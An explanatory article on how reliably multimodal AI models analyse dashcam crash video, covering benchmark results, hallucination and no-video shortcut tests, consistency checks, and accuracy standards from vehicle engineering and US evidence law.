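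CrashChat may have scored low because its training tied it to particular questions and styles of answer. Unfamiliar footage is unlikely to be the reason, since about 82% of DashBench's clips come from MM-AU, as did CrashChat's crash videos. The 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL averaged only two points more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Which events the models missed

Manalu and colleagues publish results by category for only one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, averaged over the five prompts. It did best on hazards that are visible in a single image. It correctly explained 63% of the animal hazards (only 12 clips) and 87% of the flooded roads (only three clips). It explained just 2.4% of the 67 clips of wrong-way driving and none of the 17 clips of dangerous overtaking. To recognise those events, a model has to work out how the vehicles are moving and where they should be.

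It also did worse when the ego vehicle was in the collision. Combining the published categories gives a score of about 10% for the 363 collisions that involved the ego vehicle and 20% for the 527 that involved only other road users. Part of the reason may be that a forward camera often cannot show where its own vehicle was hit. The lower score is the relevant one for analysing a fleet's own crashes, because the ego vehicle is involved in all of them.

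### Weak points in the benchmark

Every DashBench clip contains an event that the researchers classified as unusual or dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. GPT-5 scored slightly lower, at 97.8%. This figure is its recall, and there is no corresponding false alarm rate. The prompt also encourages a "yes" because it includes the question "What unusual or dangerous event is happening in this scene?" before the model has decided whether there is one.

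Some of the events are hardly dangerous. In 134 clips, the labelled event is a car or truck overtaking the ego vehicle. A model that describes such a clip as normal traffic could be judging reasonably, but the benchmark counts this as an error. These clips cannot explain most of the failures. Even if GPT-5 had failed on all 134, leaving them out would raise its best score only to about 50%.

OpenAI's 2025 model o3 drafted each reference answer from three images and the name of the event category. A person then corrected the draft against all 16 images, and three others had to approve it unanimously. The corrections should have removed most factual errors, but the drafts may still have influenced which details the answers mention. That could have helped GPT-5, which is also an OpenAI model. Each answer describes only one event, in about one sentence, so a model gets no credit for reporting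 a different real hazard in the same clip.

### Dangerous and harmless moments in the same clip

The newest models with DashBench scores are GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In November 2026, *Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on footage with and without hazards. The models acted as live safety monitors. At each moment, they received 31 images from the previous five seconds, decided whether to warn and rated the risk on a five-level scale. They did not have to explain an event after it was over, so the results cannot be compared directly with DashBench's.

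The test used 666 clips with a hazard, mostly from dashcams, and 259 without one. Its main measure compares each model's risk rating one second before the hazard began with its rating half a second after:

Onset score = (clips with a higher rating after + ½ × clips with equal ratings) / all clips

If the rating rises in 50 of 100 clips, stays the same in 40 and falls in 10, the score is 0.70. A model that cannot tell the two moments apart scores about 0.5. Both moments come from the same clip, so a model cannot raise its score by recognising a road or camera that often appears in crash videos.

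The onset scores in the table come from 150 hazard clips that three people also rated from the same images. The next two columns cover all the clips for the models but only a sample of clips and moments for people. The last column is explained below.

| Model | Onset score | Harmless windows flagged (%) | Hazard clips with no warning before the accident (%) | Warnings after the hazard was erased |
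|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 16 | 3.2 | 25 of 81 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.68 | 9 | 15.2 | 10 of 81 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | 7 | 15.2 | 10 of 81 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | 9 | 20.7 | 10 of 81 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.56 | 13 | 7.4 | 31 of 81 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.56 | 4 | 52.3 | 8 of 81 |
| People | 0.73 | 13 | 10 | 6 of 81 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon came close to the average human score and matched the lowest-scoring of the three human raters. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the fewest hazards, partly because it warned so often. One second before the hazard began, it warned on 57% of the 150 clips, while people warned on 25%. Nemotron had the fewest false alarms but gave no warning in more than half of the hazard clips. Reporting only missed hazards or only false alarms would make one of these two models look excellent.

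Some early warnings were justified, since in 29% of the accident clips from MM-AU, at least two of the three people had already warned before the official start of the hazard. The clips without hazards give a cleaner measure of false alarms. An hour of video contains 720 separate five-second windows, so false alarm rates of 4% to 16% would produce roughly 30 to 115 false alarms an hour. The rate could be lower on everyday driving, since the test's clips were not a random sample of it.

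A model might also warn because a junction is busy or the camera is shaking, without having noticed the hazard. To test this, Vasileva used a video editor to erase the road user who caused the accident from 207 clips. As a control, she made versions that only changed that road user's colour. Half a second before the accident, GPT-6 Astra's warning rate was 62 percentage points lower with the road user erased than recoloured. The difference was 49 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16 for Nemotron.

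An audit of 100 twins found that the editor had actually removed the road user in 81. In those clips, the edit lowered GPT-6 Astra's warning rate by 77 percentage points. In the other 19, where the removal failed, the edit made no clear difference for any model. This is good evidence that the newer models were reacting to the hazard itself.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 81 successful edits still drew a warning. The figure for people comes from one observer who did not know which clips had been edited. Not all of these warnings were mistakes, since four of the observer's six were about the camera car's own swerve, which remained in the video after the editor had erased its cause. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3-Flash warned far more often than the observer, and usually on different clips.

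The models' stated reasons gave little sign of invented road users. In a preliminary check, Vasileva inspected 26 windows in which a model still mentioned the type of road user that the editor had tried to erase. In 22 of them, a road user of that type was visible. In two others, the model mentioned a road user that was not there, but hedged its answer. This suggests that the newer models invent road users less often than some of those in DashBench, but the check was small and covered only one way of inventing them.

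### Showing only the dangerous seconds

Manalu and colleagues tested whether removing the ordinary footage around an event would reduce omissions. They used the 823 DashBench clips in which the event took up less than half the video. They again gave the models 16 images, but took all of them from the event itself.

| Model | Whole clip (%) | Event only (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.4 | 38.2 | 3.8 |
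| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.7 | 38.0 | 4.3 |
| Ovis2.5 9B | 15.7 | 17.7 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 17.8 | 18.6 | 0.8 |

These gains are probably close to the largest that better searching could bring, because people had already marked the exact start and end of each event, whereas a program would sometimes pick the wrong seconds. Using more images did not reliably help. With 32 images from the event instead of 16, GPT-5's average fell from 38.2% to 37.1%, while InternVL3.5's rose from 10.2% to 11.3%.

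Shortening the clip can also remove useful context. When asked what was unusual, GPT-5 scored 1.2 points lower on the shortened clips and Qwen3-VL 4.4 points lower. A sudden lane change is easier to recognise as unusual after a few seconds of steady driving. An investigator could give the model both the whole clip and a close look at the event, as the winning entry in the ACCIDENT challenge did.

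### Changing how the model chooses words

Other remedies try to make a model rely more on the images and less on patterns it learned from text. They need no further training. Two of the three methods that Manalu and colleagues tried compute the score of each possible next word twice, once with the proper images and once with a deliberately spoiled version:

Final score = proper score + 0.5 × (proper score − spoiled score)

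Suppose "cyclist" scores 2.0 with both the proper and the spoiled images, while "pedestrian" scores 1.8 with the proper images and 1.2 with the spoiled ones. The final score is still 2.0 for "cyclist" but rises to 2.1 for "pedestrian", so the model now chooses "pedestrian". The method favours words that depend on information missing from the spoiled images. TRiCD makes the spoiled version by shuffling the images, and SECOND makes it by keeping only the middle one.

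The researchers tested these methods on one small model, InternVL3.5 8B. TRiCD raised its average from 8.6% to 9.8%, and SECOND raised it to 9.0%. Even these gains are doubtful, because the unmodified model averaged 10.8% in five repeat runs of the judging, more than either method achieved. The researchers do not explain why this differs from the 8.6% in the main result.

The third method, VDGD, has the model describe the video first and then adds that description to the prompt for the real question. It lowered the average to 7.2%, probably because the first step uses DashBench's "describe" prompt, and this model's descriptions captured the event in only 6.6% of clips. In most cases, the model therefore based its answer on a description that omitted the event.

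Emphasising parts of the image itself also has mixed effects. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses the model's own attention to choose which image regions to emphasise. The tests in October 2026 used five models with 10 billion parameters or fewer, on clear images and images with artificial glare, fog, blur or a partly blocked lens.

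On one set of questions about objects in traffic, glare cut Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, and the method restored 5.4 of the 12.6 points lost. On the same questions, the method made LLaVA-OneVision less accurate in every condition. It improved the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 by about seven points on driving-theory questions but made it worse at multi-image questions about distance and direction. Emphasising part of an image adds no information about movement, so this kind of method is unlikely to help models recognise wrong-way driving or tell a collision from a near-miss.

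### Models that check their own captions

A model can also check its statements for consistency. Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations*, using 1,840 traffic images, half from Waymo's cars in the United States and half from Gothenburg, Sweden. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA captioned the images.

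The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes five captions for the same image.
2. A program splits the first caption into sentences, such as "There are cyclists."
3. A checking model answers whether each of the other four captions supports each sentence.
4. The program deletes any sentence that fewer than half of them support.

The checking model receives only text, so it can compare the captions with each other but not with the image.

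The effect on the captions can be calculated from the study's published rates. The table gives the percentage of captions that named no type of road user that was absent, and the percentage that named every type that was present. GPT-4o checked the captions for both measures.

| Captions by | Nothing invented, before | Nothing invented, after | Nothing left out, before | Nothing left out, after |
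|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| LLaVA | 86.1 | 93.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 |

The article's text gives somewhat different starting figures, such as 76.4% instead of 86.1% for LLaVA, but the pattern is clear. Deleting sentences removed about half of LLaVA's inventions, but it also removed true sentences, so more captions left out a road user. For GPT-4o, which seldom invented anything, the check made the captions worse overall. The check also cannot repair omissions, because if the first caption leaves out a pedestrian, there is no sentence about that pedestrian to check.

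The researchers also used agreement between captions to flag whole captions as unreliable. GPT-4o flagged 8.5% of its own captions that contained an invented road user and 6.0% of those that did not, which is barely better than flagging at random. When Llama 3 did the checking, it flagged none of the captions that contained an invented road user.

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues report that the method worked less well at dawn, at dusk and at night. Their figures for the Waymo images support this only in part. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3.6% of its correct captions by day and 12.4% at night. For LLaVA's captions, the share rose from 11.7% to 22.5%. Captions of dark scenes probably vary more, which leaves more true sentences without support. But of the GPT-4o captions that passed the check, 93.4% were free of inventions by day and 100% were at night.

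In the follow-up *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (July 2025) had people judge every sentence in captions of 500 Waymo images. GPT-4o's sentences were 99.6% correct, but it missed about 22% of the road users in Waymo's labels. LLaVA missed about 44% and often added fire hydrants and parking meters that were not there.

When the models checked their own sentences, GPT-4o accepted 59% of its wrong sentences and LLaVA accepted 75%. GPT-4o also rejected 8.6% of its correct sentences. Of 1,000 GPT-4o sentences, about four would be wrong, and the check would remove about two of those along with some 85 correct ones. This makes the check poorly suited to safety investigations, since one of the 85 might be the only mention of a pedestrian.

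### Why repeated answers can agree on the same error

The consistency check adapts SelfCheckGPT. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) explains that this method assumes models mostly hallucinate when they are uncertain. An uncertain model should give different answers each time it is asked, and the differences expose the error. The check fails when the model confidently repeats the same mistake.

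Suppose a model has a fixed probability of mentioning a particular road user each time it captions an image. A sentence about that road user in the first caption is kept if at least two of the other four captions also mention it.

| Probability of a mention in each caption | Chance that the sentence survives |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 90% | 99.6% |

The check treats real and invented objects the same way. If a model adds a nonexistent parking meter to 90% of its captions of a city street, the check will almost never remove it. If the model includes a real pedestrian in the shadows in only 30% of its captions, the check will delete that pedestrian in about two out of three cases. Generating more captions would make both results more certain but no more accurate.

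Repeated answers also rely on the same images and the same learned patterns. If an image was too dark or came a moment too late, every answer lacks the same information, which may be why voting helped the video pipelines so little.

Newer models can be consistently wrong too. Vasileva ran 801 of the windows through each model a second time. GPT-6 Astra's two decisions agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93, yet it gave no warning before the accident in 15.2% of the hazard clips. A second run would probably also have missed most of those accidents.

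A model's confidence is not a dependable warning either. Mammen and colleagues found that, for Qwen3.5-9B on questions about objects in traffic, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 49.5 percentage points on clear images to 63.4 with glare. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed at about 92% or 93%.

A useful check therefore has to use evidence that is independent of the model's answers. Telemetry can provide this for collisions and hard braking. If five captions agree that traffic was flowing normally but the vehicle's speed dropped from 30 mph to zero in half a second, a person should watch the video.

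## Whether benchmark scores show that a model used the video

A model can answer a question about a crash correctly without using the video. Language models learn the typical causes of crashes from text, and the answer choices can contain further hints. Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models, score a correct guess the same as a correct observation. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model used the video.

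The simplest check is a no-video test, which repeats the question with the video removed. In June 2026, Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues ran this test on four crash benchmarks in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*. On one of them, the models scored higher without the video.

### How to answer without looking

That benchmark was MM-AU, the dashcam collection that supplied CrashChat's crash videos. Its only question is "What is the reason for the accident in this video?" In *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) took the correct reasons from a pool of 110 sentences and placed each beside four wrong ones. The wrong options include general causes such as speeding, causes tied to a location, random sentences from the pool, and sentences with a key term swapped, such as "ego-car" for "car".

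An invented question in the same style might offer these options:

- A. The weather is extreme.
- B. A vehicle runs the red light at the intersection.
- C. A car turns without noticing the pedestrian.
- D. The ego-car turns without noticing the pedestrian.
- E. A vehicle brakes suddenly on the main road.

C and D differ by one term, which suggests that one is the correct answer and the other an altered copy. Someone who notices this can guess between them and be right half the time, instead of one time in five when guessing among all the options. Someone who knows about crashes could also narrow the options to this pair, because failing to notice other road users is the main cause of pedestrian crashes in MM-AU, but they would need the video to tell which car was turning.

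### Two measures of dependence on video

Korkut and colleagues define two measures:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy expected by chance

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

InternVL 3.5 8B, an open model from 2025, answered 60.33% of the MM-AU questions correctly without video and 50.88% with it. Random guessing would average 20% because each question has five options.

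Blind Gap = 60.33 − 20 = 40.33 points

Visual Gain = 50.88 − 60.33 = −9.45 points

A model that ignored the video completely would have a Visual Gain of zero. InternVL's negative figure means that the video affected its answers and changed at least 9% of them from correct to wrong. But Visual Gain measures only the net change, so LLaVA-OneVision's −0.24 on MM-AU could mean either that the model ignored the video or that the video corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

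The table gives averages for the audit's four multimodal models, which each have 7 or 8 billion parameters and received 16 evenly spaced images per video. Accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without video | With video | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0 | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
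| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0 | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 25.2 | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |

With video, models scored highest on VRU-Accident, which covers crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, but they could have reached three-quarters of that accuracy without the video. The benchmark's 6,000 questions draw on 437 different accident reasons, so a few repeated answers probably don't explain the high Blind Gap. Papers still use the benchmark to report progress, as *EvoVAU* (2026) did in November.

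SUTD-TrafficQA provides the best evidence that models used the video. Xu, Huang and Liu (2021) limited how often the same answer could be correct in the benchmark and ran their own no-video test. Their best text-only model scored 26.7%, barely above chance. Five years later, InternVL 3.5 scored 33.6% without video. Better language models may find hints that older ones missed, or may have been trained on the published answers, so an old no-video result does not guarantee that a benchmark is still sound. With video, the four models averaged 42.7%, far below the 95.4% that people scored in 2021.

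The low Visual Gain on AccidentBench may reflect the test conditions. Some of the videos last about 16 minutes, so the 16 images taken from each can be a minute apart and miss the crash. The answers were hard to guess without the video, but the models also did poorly with it.

*AccidentBench* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 54.9% on easy crash questions and 48.3% on medium ones. The easy questions have about three options and the medium ones six, so chance is roughly 33% and 17%. GPT-5 therefore beat chance by about 22 points on the easy questions and 32 on the medium ones. These margins don't show how much the video helped, because the paper gives no baseline scores without video.

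### Why video lowered the scores on MM-AU

Korkut and colleagues checked whether the models had received too few images by raising the number for InternVL 2.5 from 8 to 64 and then 256, but accuracy fell with each increase. They concluded that the benchmark was at fault because models could often answer its questions from text alone. Guessable questions explain the high scores without video, but not why adding video would make the answers worse. Part of the reason may be that the models handle many images poorly, as Gemini 1.5 did on the DRAMA clips.

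Wrong reference answers could also make scores a less reliable sign that a model used the video. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an MM-AU clip whose labelled cause is a speeding motorcycle, although the more direct cause appears to be that it was travelling the wrong way. A model could be marked wrong for noticing the wrong-way riding, when guessing speeding, one of the most common causes in the collection, would have been marked correct.

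Nobody has established how common such errors are in MM-AU. *From Detection to Understanding* (2026) reports that experts corrected 37.1% of the machine-written reference answers for a different set of traffic clips. Most corrections were small, but 5% to 10% of the items for each task needed changes to the responsible party, the cause or the interpretation of the event. Errors that common could explain much of a 4.6-point loss if they tended to favour typical causes.

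Korkut and colleagues also point to repeated wording in the answers. In one example, every model chose the correct answer without the video. The same phrase is the correct answer 234 times in MM-AU. In another example, every model without video chose a wrong option with very similar wording.

That repetition helps to explain the Blind Gap, but the models must have used other hints too. Even if the audit's 2,453 questions included all 234 cases, those cases would make up only 9.5% of the questions, whereas the average Blind Gap was 33 points. The audit doesn't show why the models preferred the phrase. The phrase may resemble common descriptions of crashes, or MM-AU, which has been public since 2024, may have been in the models' training data.

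### Finding the questions that need the video

An average cannot show which questions a model can answer from text alone. Korkut and colleagues therefore calculate a Shortcut Score for each question:

Shortcut Score = T − V

T measures how easily text-only models can answer the question. It is the average score of three models, where a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on the model's confidence. V measures how much the video raises the probability that two multimodal models assign to the correct answer. It is the average rise divided by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of answer options.

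Suppose two of the three text-only models answer a five-option question correctly, contributing 0.6 and 0.5 to T, and the third is wrong. T is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 0.37. If the video raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 in one multimodal model and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the other, V is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and the Shortcut Score is about −0.13. If the video changes neither probability, V is 0 and the score is about 0.37.

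Korkut and colleagues kept questions with a score of 0.1 or less, so they would keep the question in the first case and remove it in the second. This method can keep a question that text-only models answer correctly, as long as the video adds enough evidence.

They compared it with B-Clean, a simpler filter from *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). In their version, B-Clean removes every question that either of two models answers correctly without video. The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision, which neither filter used.

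| Filter | MM-AU questions | Blind Gap | Visual Gain | VRU-Accident questions | Blind Gap | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,453 | 25.7 | −0.2 | 6,000 | 25.1 | 12.9 |
| Shortcut Score | 836 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 4,088 | 18.8 | 25.5 |
| B-Clean | 701 | −5.0 | 8.6 | 2,709 | −3.2 | 30.6 |

The Visual Gains for B-Clean in this table are recalculated from the published accuracies and Blind Gaps. Korkut and colleagues instead report −19.9 and −10.7, and conclude that B-Clean discards the questions for which video is useful. Those figures don't match their definition of Visual Gain. On VRU-Accident, they appear to have subtracted the accuracy with video on the full benchmark instead of the accuracy without video on the filtered benchmark. With the correction, B-Clean does slightly better than the Shortcut Score on both measures, and the main advantage of the Shortcut Score is that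 it keeps more questions. B-Clean removes some questions only because a model guessed the answer correctly. With five options, two models guessing at random would remove 36% of the questions.

Filtering made MM-AU a better test of whether a model uses video, but it removed two-thirds of the questions. Korkut and colleagues also cite the text-only models' scores, which fell to chance or below on the remaining questions. These scores are weak evidence because the filter chose which questions to remove based on those same models' correct answers. LLaVA-OneVision's results are more convincing.

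Training on crash data can raise a score without making a model depend more on the video. After Korkut and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B on traffic accidents, its MM-AU accuracy with video rose from 47.9% to 50.9%, but it still scored higher without the video. Its Blind Gap stayed at about 35 points, and on the filtered MM-AU questions it grew from 19 to 24 points. On SUTD-TrafficQA, by contrast, the same training raised the model's Visual Gain from 12 to 18 points.

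### Larger models and other kinds of question

All the models in the audit were open and fairly small, and every question was multiple-choice. DashBench requires free-text answers, which removes the hints that answer options give, but a model can still guess a typical cause.

Larger models can also score well without images. Asadi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six general and medical benchmarks, two of which used video. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that normally scores 80% on a four-option test would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random. None of the six benchmarks was about crashes, and all four models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

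Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A no-video test should therefore keep the question's wording unchanged, or it may understate how much a model can answer from text.

Without such a warning, models often describe images they never received. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average, sometimes inventing details such as number plates. If a video fails to upload, an investigator could therefore receive a confident account of a crash based on no footage, and the account alone wouldn't reveal this. *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains that even when a model has received an image, its output cannot show whether the model relied on the image, so a tester has to compare answers with and without it.

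Questions about good practice are particularly easy to answer from general knowledge. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a test based on videos of dementia care, the strongest model answered every general safety question correctly without any images. When asked whether the carer in the clip had responded appropriately, it scored 50%, no better than chance.

Recent driving scores may reflect a similar difference. In *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% on questions about planning, hypothetical changes and whether an action was reasonable, slightly above the human score of 93.2%. On questions about how things moved, it scored 68.9% and people scored 86.7%. The model may reason better than it perceives movement, or the reasoning questions may be easier to guess. Testing the model without the video would help to separate these explanations.

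### Unusual crashes

Suppose 90 out of 100 crashes have the usual cause for their type. A model that always gives the usual cause scores 90% but is wrong about the other ten. Those ten are likely to matter most to an investigator, because they may reveal an unknown defect or hazard. The dragging in the Cruise crash, for example, is not part of a typical collision.

This consequence for unusual crashes is an inference, because Korkut and colleagues did not compare common and rare causes. A model that guesses when the video is unclear might still recognise an unusual crash when the evidence is clear. A direct test would measure accuracy separately for common and rare causes, with and without the video.

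The closest evidence comes mostly from cooking videos. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) tested six models after rearranging the steps, replacing the video with black images or substituting an unrelated video. When the models made a mistake, they gave the answer that would normally be expected 56% to 70% of the time, compared with 2.6% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the rearranged videos, answering correctly for 69.1% of them, but it recognised that a black video showed nothing only 9.3% of the time.

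In the same study's driving clips, models repeatedly stated that a car had stayed in its lane when it had changed lanes. The models may have missed the movement rather than overridden what the images showed. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the researchers found little usable information about camera movement even in the vision encoder's output. Prompting such a model to trust the images would not supply information that the encoder had failed to capture.

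In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) fine-tuned small open models to decide whether a driver in real accident videos should stop, slow down or continue. They then masked parts of the images from before the collision. VideoLLaMA2 7B changed its decision in 43% of cases when they masked the object that caused the accident, 40% for irrelevant objects and 41% for background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden.

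Newer models do better on a similar test. GPT-6 Astra warned far less often when Vasileva erased the road user who caused the accident, but Vasileva did not ask it to explain the crash. A model could notice the right vehicle and still give the usual reason for what that vehicle did.

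## Testing a tool before it is used in an investigation

An investigator needs to know how often a model will be wrong on a particular job with a particular kind of recording. A benchmark score is of limited use for this, so a test should be designed around the job.

| Use | Most harmful error | Who would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting recordings | Missing a real event | Usually nobody, because people watch only the flagged clips |
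| Coding reports | Entering a guess where the report has no information | A second coder, but only in the reports that person rechecks |
| Reconstruction | Leaving out an event or getting the order wrong | An investigator who compares the account with the full video and telemetry |
| Cause | Giving a plausible but wrong cause | Engineers who replay the failure without the suspected cause, or nobody until it happens again |

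When a model codes reports, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. If it miscodes 50 of 1,000 reports and the errors are scattered, the totals barely change. But if all 50 errors change "unknown" to "no injury", the crashes will look less harmful than they were. Someone who rechecks 50 reports at random would expect to find only two or three of the errors, probably too few to notice the pattern.

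### What official investigators have published

US agencies have published more about how they will approve AI tools than about how well any tool works. In 2024, the NTSB had no AI uses that it was required to report. Federal News Network reported that an NTSB official discussed using AI to remove personal information from records and label old files.

The agency's later plan, NTSB (2025), requires testing, a legal review and approval by an internal board before any AI system goes into use. The board must consider whether a proposed tool could influence an investigation's conclusions or the agency's safety recommendations. Staff must immediately suspend a system that breaks the rules. The agency was also revising its guidance on generative AI, with safeguards for investigative work and more freedom for administrative tasks. The plan sets no minimum accuracy and does not describe how to run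 the tests.

By November 2026, the NTSB was in the early stages of using AI. Warren Randolph, its chief data officer and acting head of aviation safety, gave transcription as an example in Aviation International News' *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026). A language model focused on aviation produces a transcript, and the agency's scientists are responsible for validating it. Staff must declare any AI use, and the agency uses closed models to keep sensitive material private. Transcription is a relatively safe first use because a scientist can replay the recording and correct each word.

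Neither the plan nor Randolph's remarks describe a multimodal model analysing crash video. NHTSA does not appear to have published an accuracy test of such a model on crash recordings either. Its parent department, DOT, lists its AI uses in the *Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* ("super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI), but being listed is not evidence of accuracy. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, was still "exploring opportunities" to use AI, according to its *M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (2025).

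An investigator who wants to use a multimodal model on crash video has no official accuracy standard to follow, but vehicle engineering and the law of evidence each offer a partial substitute.

### Borrowing from vehicle engineering

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Part 8 includes a method that combines two ratings to determine how much confidence engineers need in a software tool, such as a program that tests braking software.

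The first is tool impact (TI). A tool gets TI1 if there is a sound argument that its malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related system nor fail to detect one. Every other tool gets TI2. The second rating is tool error detection (TD), which describes how confident the engineers are that they would prevent or catch a wrong output. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence and TD3 anything lower. Together, the ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL):

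| Tool impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, which is formal evidence that the tool is fit for its purpose. TCL3 demands the strongest evidence.

The standard covers tools for developing vehicles, not for investigating crashes, so this method applies to an investigation tool only by analogy. But it draws attention to the people and records that can reveal the model's errors. If a model sorts clips and a person watches every clip it flags but nobody watches the rest, a false alarm would rate TD1 and a missed event TD3, so the tool as a whole would need TCL3. Running a separate crash detector on the telemetry could move missed collisions to TD2 without any change to the model. It would help less with near-collisions, which may produce no unusual jolt.

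The standard offers four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. Investigators who use a commercial model will usually have to validate it by testing, because they can seldom inspect its development, and earlier use counts only if the version was the same and the use was similar. For example, a year of accurate transcription would not qualify a model to analyse video.

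Under the standard, validation includes checking how a tool reacts to abnormal conditions, such as incomplete input. For a multimodal model, this could be a missing or damaged video. The analogy with ordinary tools is weaker for deciding whether a model passes or fails. Engineers can compare an ordinary tool with a written specification, and can often reproduce a fault exactly. But no specification covers every crash a model might have to describe, so validation can only estimate how often the model is wrong.

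### What a court would ask

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It has a sufficient basis in facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

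In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the expert's method and how often it is wrong. An expert who relies on a model's account of a crash should expect both questions. State courts, which hear many crash cases, have their own rules.

Federal law bars the NTSB's accident reports, including its findings on probable cause, from civil suits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. The evidence rules therefore matter more for a model used by a police reconstructionist, an insurer or an expert hired by one side than for one used by the NTSB.

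Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert uses AI to reach an opinion. It is less clear whether it applies when someone offers the AI's output without an expert, for example through a technician who uploaded the video and printed the answer. The committee that drafts the evidence rules proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's four requirements to that output.

Rule 707 is not in force. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In May, the committee decided not to advance it, and in June the judiciary's senior rules committee left it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee planned to hear from technology experts in October, partly to consider whether the rule was needed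 at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now slowly moving toward shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules cover complex computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). One witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) searched case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both accounts could be true, because the witness looked only for generative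 AI, while the committee is also concerned about systems such as facial recognition.

The committee has since revised the draft. The new text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

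The draft's explanatory note has no legal force, but it is a useful guide to what a judge might ask about a crash analysis tool:

- Is the information that went into the system good enough to produce a valid result?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar to this case?
- What records does it keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and can the other side get access to it?
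- Has the other side received enough information about how and why it works?

The second question would rule out many published results. For example, a test on dashcam clips of collisions between cars would be weak support for a model's account of a warehouse robot striking a worker.

The note also says that when nobody can explain how a system works, a judge should usually find that the side offering its output as evidence has not proved it reliable. It adds that an expert could overcome this problem by describing how the system was trained and presenting validation studies with a low error rate. Such testimony is probably the most realistic way to satisfy a court about a multimodal model, because the model's written reasons may not reflect what produced its answer.

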